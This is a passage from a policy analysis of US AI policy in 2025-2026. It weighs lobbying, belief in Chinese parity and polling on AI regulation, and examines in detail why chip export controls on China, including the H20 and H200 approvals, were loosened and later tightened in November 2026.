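The party platform almost completely explains the revocation. It also explains Trump's promise at the July launch that the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality", and much of the language about censorship in Vance's speech and Lutnick's announcement. But the platform does not mention state laws, and a party that usually defends states' rights needed some other reason to override them.

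Industry lobbying fills part of that gap. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Thierer cited the group's research in both his statements to Congress. In August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Transformer also documents close ties between technology investors and the officials in charge of AI policy, including Sacks and Vance.

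Lobbying and belief in parity partly overlap as explanations, because lobbyists may succeed by persuading officials that China is about to win. The two can be distinguished by whether people changed the policies they supported when they changed their estimates of China's progress. For the most part they did not, as the records of Thierer and Sacks show.

People with similar views about China took different positions on regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought in 2025 that Chinese developers were less than a year behind, and in 2026 his company asked for a regulator with the power to block releases. Cruz and Blackburn had access to the same facts about DeepSeek but took opposite sides on the moratorium. An official's general attitude to regulation, or to large technology companies, predicts their position much better than their estimate of the gap does.

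This is strong evidence about the people who argued most loudly, who are the least likely to change their minds, but weaker evidence about House members who had no settled view of AI. Some of them may have voted for the House bill partly because colleagues kept telling them China had caught up.

### What racing rhetoric does to opinion

Few researchers have measured the effect of racing rhetoric directly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes, was an early attempt. The researchers showed randomly chosen groups different short messages about an AI arms race with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. Most of the messages changed very little, but one that warned about the dangers of an arms race cut support for more military investment by 27 percent. The researchers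 suspected that longer messages, such as articles or videos, might have a larger effect. They did not ask about regulation, and reading a paragraph in a survey is a much weaker experience than living through a week in which the stock market crashes.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied the language of official policy in the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They treated terms as connected if they appeared within 15 words of each other. In the American documents, the terms with the most connections were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system". "Safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". They conclude that rivalry alone cannot explain why the three governments regulate so differently. But they pooled documents from all three years, including Biden's order, so their results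 can't show whether American language changed after R1.

Opinion polls are more direct evidence because they measure how voters weigh regulation against competition with China. Before R1, a poll reported by TIME found that a large majority were sceptical of racing China without regulation. In late March 2025, two months after the crash, Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters and found that most preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, a majority gave a similar answer to a question that mentioned possibly ceding the lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

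Two other polls from 2026 had similar results, though interested groups paid for both. A coalition of artists' organisations commissioned the first, which Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The second, published in June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. Overriding state laws was the least popular idea it tested (AIPI, *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026).

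The public's support for rules does not depend on believing that the United States is safely ahead. In a survey from the same month, Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, though many were unsure (Pew Research Center). Voters were more inclined than almost any official quoted in 2025 to believe that China had matched or passed the United States, and most still wanted regulation. These results come from separate polls, so they do not show whether the same people held both views.

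Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. So the race argument appealed more to Trump's supporters than to the country as a whole, which may help explain why his officials used it so often and why it had so little effect in the Senate.

### How an argument can matter without being the cause

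The best reply to all this is that politicians rarely act for a single reason. On 28 January 2025, Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank, wrote in *What DeepSeek's breakthrough says (and doesn't say) about the 'AI race'* (Thibaut, 2025) that race framing "creates narrative leeway for bad faith arguments" that governing AI at home would hobble the United States. On her account, the framing can do harm even if the people using it have other motives, because it makes their position respectable and leaves less room to discuss a particular rule's drawbacks and benefits.

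The parity argument could have changed a decision only if the decision was close. The revocation was not close, because Trump had promised it twice. The December order was not close either, because he could sign it without persuading anyone in Congress. The moratorium needed votes, and the argument may have helped it get through committee, but it still failed in the Senate.

Belief in parity may have had a larger effect on proposals that nobody made. After cancelling Biden's order, Trump could have kept a narrower duty to report dangerous capabilities, and some Republicans might have supported one on security grounds. After R1, anyone proposing this would have had to explain why American companies should face a new requirement while DeepSeek caught up. Congress passed no such duty in 2025. R1 may be part of the reason, but Trump's officials had shown no interest in new duties for AI companies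 before its release either.

The argument did not depend on parity either, since a country that is narrowly ahead can still lose its lead. An official who had read CAISI's figures could honestly have kept making it. A critic would have to show that a particular safety rule causes little delay, or that it prevents enough harm to justify the delay. Better estimates of Chinese models would help show how much a month's delay matters, since that depends on the size of the lead, but they would not show whether the rule prevents enough harm to justify it.

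## Whether belief in parity led to looser chip export controls

Trump had promised much of his AI safety policy before R1 existed. His chip policy is harder to explain, because his administration tightened the controls on China in April 2025 and then loosened export rules three times. The last of these decisions, the approval of H200 sales in December, is the only one for which there is direct evidence that a belief in parity mattered. That belief was about Huawei's hardware, and DeepSeek's models were at most a secondary factor.

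### Four decisions in 2025

| Month | Decision | Effect | Reason officials gave | Parity claim behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce requires a licence for H20 sales to China | Tighter | The chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer | Neither |
| May | Commerce drops Biden's worldwide chip rule | Looser | The rule would hold back the spread of American AI | Neither |
| July | The administration agrees to license the H20 again | Looser | The chip is old, and selling it takes business from Huawei | Chip parity, for a weak chip only |
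| December | Trump approves H200 sales to China | Looser | The chip is behind Nvidia's best and could take business from Huawei; in private, reportedly, that Huawei's systems are comparable | Chip parity |

The April restriction may have been a response to R1. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, 2025) presents it as one, arguing that DeepSeek had shown Chinese AI to be far more advanced than many people suspected. If that is right, alarm about Chinese models first led to tighter chip controls, as Doshi had thought it might. But the paper offers no evidence beyond the order of events, and the restriction came almost three months after R1. The administration was also already getting stricter. In March it had added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, which names companies that American firms cannot supply without a licence.

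The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce dropped in May, dated from 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that the rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced limits on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect a refusal. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees export controls, later told Congress that the rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His argument concerns sales to the rest of the world and doesn't depend on whether China has caught up in AI.

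The repeal did help China, apparently by accident. David Feith, who had handled technology policy on the National Security Council, described the problem to a Senate committee in June 2026 (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Since 2022 the controls had also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The Biden administration moved the restriction on subsidiaries into the Diffusion Rule. When Trump's officials stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it, a Chinese company still could not buy Blackwell chips for use in China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could buy them. Commerce did not clarify that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026, a year later.

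Officials did appeal to a kind of chip parity to justify the July decision, as when Trump said in August that China already had an equivalent of the weakened H20. But Kessler had told Congress on 12 June that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He added that Americans should not have "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

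### What officials reportedly believed about Huawei

The evidence about Trump's December decision comes mainly from one unnamed person who knew about the deliberations. According to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump approved the H200 sales after concluding that they carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with every kind to overwhelm Huawei.

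Moolenaar quoted more of the Bloomberg story in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. White House officials had focused on CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. They found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 of its most advanced Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

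Belief in model parity may have contributed to looser controls. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) cites people familiar with White House thinking, who said that some officials believed the controls had more or less failed. Albergotti attributed this belief to "world class" models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and to Huawei's rapid progress in hardware. But good Chinese models are poor evidence that the controls had failed, since DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia chips and was saying publicly that it needed more compute.

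### One system against another

The officials were right about CloudMatrix. Moolenaar conceded that one CloudMatrix system beats one NVL72. But Huawei's system uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72, so Huawei needs 5.3 times as many. If the two systems perform equally, each Huawei chip delivers about 19 percent (72/384) of an Nvidia chip's performance.

This agrees with an estimate by Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who calculated from the two companies' published specifications that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's (McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*). At that ratio, the 384 Huawei chips in CloudMatrix are worth about 77 of Nvidia's, slightly more than the 72 in the NVL72. That performance reportedly persuaded officials that Huawei was comparable to Nvidia, but Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to reach it, which is evidence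 that its chips were far behind.

Using more chips also uses more electricity, but China has plenty. Moolenaar quoted SemiAnalysis: "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." Huawei's approach is limited instead by a small supply of chips, since every CloudMatrix uses 384 of them.

By Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips, Huawei could have built about 520 CloudMatrix systems in 2025 if it had used every chip for them. Those chips would have been equivalent to about 40,000 of Nvidia's best. Nvidia expected to make four to five million AI chips that year, about 80 percent of them Blackwells.

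Other estimates of Huawei's output were higher than Kessler's. People familiar with the company's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have enough processor parts for many more, but only enough high-bandwidth memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000. Washington had restricted that memory in December 2024. To account for this uncertainty, McGuire ran his calculation twice, once with the high end of the public estimates and once with double that number.

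The table gives McGuire's results for Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's. The rows for Kessler and the White House scale his percentages to their chip numbers, taking "a few million" to mean three million.

| Year and assumption | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Kessler | 200,000 | About 1% |
| 2025, McGuire's middle case | 400,000 | Under 3% |
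| 2025, McGuire's high case | 800,000 | About 5% |
| 2026, McGuire's high case | 2 million | About 4% |
| 2026, White House forecast | 3 million | Roughly 7% |
| 2027, McGuire's high case | 4 million | About 2% |

In McGuire's high case, Huawei's output grows fivefold in two years, but its share still falls by more than half. He expected Nvidia to make more chips each year and each new design to be much more powerful. According to Huawei's published plans, its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, would have less processing power than the 910C. McGuire calculated that by late 2027 Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's.

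The White House could have seen the problem without a better forecast, because even with three million 910Cs, Huawei would have supplied less than a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia. Officials had compared one system with another and left out how many each company could build. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of a larger successor by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks.

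The forecast was also doubtful because it required Huawei to increase its output at least tenfold from Kessler's figure in a year. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack 2025), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited reports that China might triple its production of advanced chips in 2026. Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C in quantity at all. The research firm TechInsights had taken apart some 910Cs and found critical components from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company, in violation of American controls, and had since stopped. McGuire thought the weakness of the 950 series might also indicate that Chinese factories were struggling without that supply.

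McGuire and Moolenaar both want strict controls, and McGuire's figures depend on assumptions about factories that nobody outside China can inspect. But his simplifications mostly favour Huawei. He used each company's advertised performance, although DeepSeek's researchers had found that the 910C did only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. He also left out other chipmakers. By his estimate, 300,000 chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company, would add 12 percent to Huawei's 2025 total in the high case, while Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's.

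Estimates cited in 2026 were lower still. Feith gave the Senate figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which measured chip production in equivalents of the Nvidia B300, a leading Blackwell chip. The institute expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei to produce 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 percent as much. Three million 910Cs would have been equivalent to about 600,000 B300s, nearly four times the top of the range for Huawei.

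### What comparable systems could justify

The system comparison was still relevant to the risk from a few users with priority access to Huawei's chips. A Chinese military laboratory with such access could assemble a system as good as an American one without buying anything from Nvidia. Officials who worried mainly about these users could reasonably conclude that H200 sales would add little danger.

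But the controls had a wider aim, which McGuire described as keeping China from gathering the enormous numbers of chips needed to develop and run AI at scale. H200s would greatly help China do both. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, and Huawei did not plan to release a better chip until the end of 2027. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would make up about 9 percent of Nvidia's computing power for the year. That is more than double what Huawei would make in McGuire's high case, so China would get more than three times as much new computing power as Huawei alone could provide.

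Officials do not seem to have fully believed in parity. The NVL72 is a Blackwell system, so anyone who thought Huawei had matched it had no security reason to withhold Blackwell chips. But Trump withheld them, declining to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for that market, and some officials saw the H200 as a compromise after Nvidia had pushed for it, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Part of the justification for the H200 was that it was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips. That makes sense only if a chip 18 months behind is still less useful than the best China could get.

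So the most likely explanation is that officials held a vaguer belief, that Huawei was close enough to make an older Nvidia chip safe to sell. They still seriously overestimated Huawei's supply. They had Kessler's figure and could easily have multiplied it by the performance of a single chip to estimate that supply.

### The case for keeping China dependent

In public, the administration mostly relied on an argument that does not depend on China having reached parity. It said that selling good American chips to Chinese companies would keep them writing software for those chips and deprive Huawei of the customers and income it needs to improve, while blocking sales would give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia made the same argument after the H200 decision, saying that three years of "overbroad export controls" had strengthened America's foreign competitors.

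Brookings set out the longer-term version of this argument in August 2025. Huawei sells many phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Future AI products will often run partly on the device and partly in a data centre, so countries full of Huawei devices have a reason to buy Huawei's data-centre chips too. American chips can overcome this advantage as long as they are clearly better. If Huawei closes the gap, American companies could lose most of the market outside the United States. Brookings therefore favoured selling China capable chips, though not the most capable, to reduce its incentive to invest in its own.

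This argument is better than the one about CloudMatrix because it starts from the accurate premise that American chips were ahead. The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Sacks said the purpose of selling "lagging" chips was to take market share from Huawei. Chinese companies would switch to the H200 only if it were better, cheaper or easier to get than Huawei's products, and then the sale would improve their AI. If Huawei's systems were just as good and soon to be plentiful, the sale would do little harm but would also win few customers from Huawei.

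The dependence argument also assumes that Beijing would slow its own chip programme if American chips were available. Smith and Burack thought this far-fetched. China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and Xi Jinping had called for replacing foreign technology in 2020, two years before the first American controls on AI chips. They expected China to buy Nvidia's chips only until Huawei caught up. Feith pointed out that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to push it.

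These examples show that Beijing does not need American restrictions to pursue self-sufficiency, but the restrictions may still affect how quickly it gets there. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and it helps Huawei by reporting faults in its chips and adapting software to them. Advocates of control reply that the same company meanwhile has less compute for its models, and that Huawei cannot meet the extra demand without manufacturing equipment that Washington and its allies also restrict. The debate is partly about whether to accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s in return for weaker Chinese models now, and nobody has good figures for how much stronger Huawei would be.

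### Beijing's response

Washington tested the dependence argument, but Beijing mostly resisted the sales. After the administration agreed to license the H20 again, China told its companies to stop buying the chip, citing security concerns. Albergotti reported that some White House officials saw this as a win for Huawei and "went back to the drawing board". They hoped the H200 was powerful enough that China would let it in.

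Four days after Trump approved H200 exports to China, Sacks told an interviewer that the policy wasn't working. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, and suggested that the Chinese government had figured out what the Americans were trying to do. He was citing a news article, and Beijing had not announced a decision. Bloomberg reported the same day that China was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers.

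McGuire, by contrast, thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to bargain for something better, because Chinese companies were so short of compute that any American chip would help them. The H200 approval fits that explanation, since China turned down one chip and was then offered a much stronger one. If he was right, American officials misread a negotiating tactic as a sign of Huawei's strength.

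Events in 2026 support both explanations to some extent. Commerce began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January and had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. But Feith said no H200s had reached China by April, and in July Kessler called exports so far "minimal".

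In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

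Chinese companies still badly wanted the H200, so Beijing's refusal was not evidence of chip parity. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Officials in Beijing reportedly planned to allow limited purchases for training models but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running them. They are unlikely to have made that distinction if Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's for training. The distinction also fits DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025.

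The results counted against the dependence argument, at least as a reason to sell the H200. A country can become dependent on a product only if its government lets companies buy it, and Beijing was willing to accept slower progress in AI to protect its own industry. One possible exception is that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the controls, with a total list price of over $35 billion. But those were only orders, and China had banned purchases of an earlier card in the same range.

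The refusal also kept the sale from doing the damage McGuire feared. His scenario had three million H200s going to China in 2026, but probably only tens of thousands had reached the mainland by early November, apart from an unknown number that came by indirect routes. Beijing could still change its mind about the stock in Hong Kong. By McGuire's ratios, 600,000 H200s are just under 2 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, about as much as the Institute for Progress expected from Huawei all year.

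### Lobbying, trade and revenue

Belief in Huawei's strength and lobbying by Nvidia are both possible reasons for the loosening. Smith and Burack noted how closely the H20 decisions followed Jensen Huang's visits. Huang went to Mar-a-Lago to argue against the April ban and lobbied Trump at the White House in July. Trump then reversed the ban. When Commerce was slow to issue the licences, Huang returned to the White House, and in August Trump agreed to speed them up. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that months of lobbying by Huang also preceded the easing of the H200 rules.

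As with the state-law moratorium, lobbying and belief may overlap, since Huang often praised Chinese chipmakers. But lobbying alone cannot explain which chips Trump allowed, because he refused to allow the B30A, which Nvidia wanted to sell.

The clearest evidence of why officials loosened controls comes from the trade talks with China. In late May 2025 Commerce began requiring licences for sales to China of the software that engineers use to design chips. In July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries depend on. Officials traded an export control for something they needed, and Huawei's abilities were not a factor.

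The same pattern appears in measures the administration did not take. Commerce reportedly held back export controls during the tariff talks that summer. It then issued a rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries they owned at least half of, but the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Commerce had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions. By July 2026 Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

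The H200 decision fits this history. Trump announced it after a summit with Xi and said that Xi had responded positively. The trade talks help explain why Trump wanted to offer China something, but they don't explain as well why he chose this chip. Beijing had already turned down the H20, and officials had considered the views of security hawks, who thought selling Blackwells went too far. The assessment of Huawei may have mattered most in the choice of chip, by making one six times as powerful as the H20 look like a safe middle option.

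The government's share of sales was probably the weakest of these motives. The August 2025 deal was for 15 percent of revenue from Nvidia's H20 and an AMD chip, and Trump set the charge on the H200 at 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service noted two legal problems with the August deal. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute bars Commerce from charging fees for export licences. The government collects the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China, which may avoid both provisions.

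Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put potential H200 sales in China at $10 billion a year. The government's charge on those sales would bring in about $2.5 billion, a tiny amount for the federal government. The charge probably helped Trump present the sale as a good deal, but he is unlikely to have changed a major security policy for the money.

In July, Trump allowed the H20 back into China while Nvidia was lobbying and trade talks were under way. Kessler had told Congress a month earlier how few chips Huawei could make, so the lobbying and the talks were apparently enough to loosen the controls without a belief that Huawei could match Nvidia in supply. Both pressures remained in December, so Trump might well have approved some further sale even with an accurate estimate of how many chips Huawei could make. Such an estimate could more plausibly have changed which chip he approved, or how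 many.

### Tighter rules in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Commerce acted on one of the gaps Feith had described, issuing a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre that serves companies based in China and has more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after Commerce promised to do so (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

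The rule's stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies from rival countries to train advanced models on American chips. This reasoning assumes that Chinese developers still need those chips because Huawei cannot supply equally good ones in large numbers.

It may not mean that the officials who approved the H200 had changed their minds. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally writes export controls, said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised Commerce for being late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026)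 reports that Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump's suggestion is unusually direct evidence that concern for the trade truce could delay a chip control, though it is about a later case than the H200.

Smuggling and gaps in the rules probably gave China more compute than the H200 decision did. Feith cited an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total AI compute. Chinese companies could get still more by renting chips abroad.

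On 17 November, the day after the new rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. She had replaced Huang, who resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and expected to sell none in the next. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. American permission for the sales and Beijing's limits on imports were both still in place.
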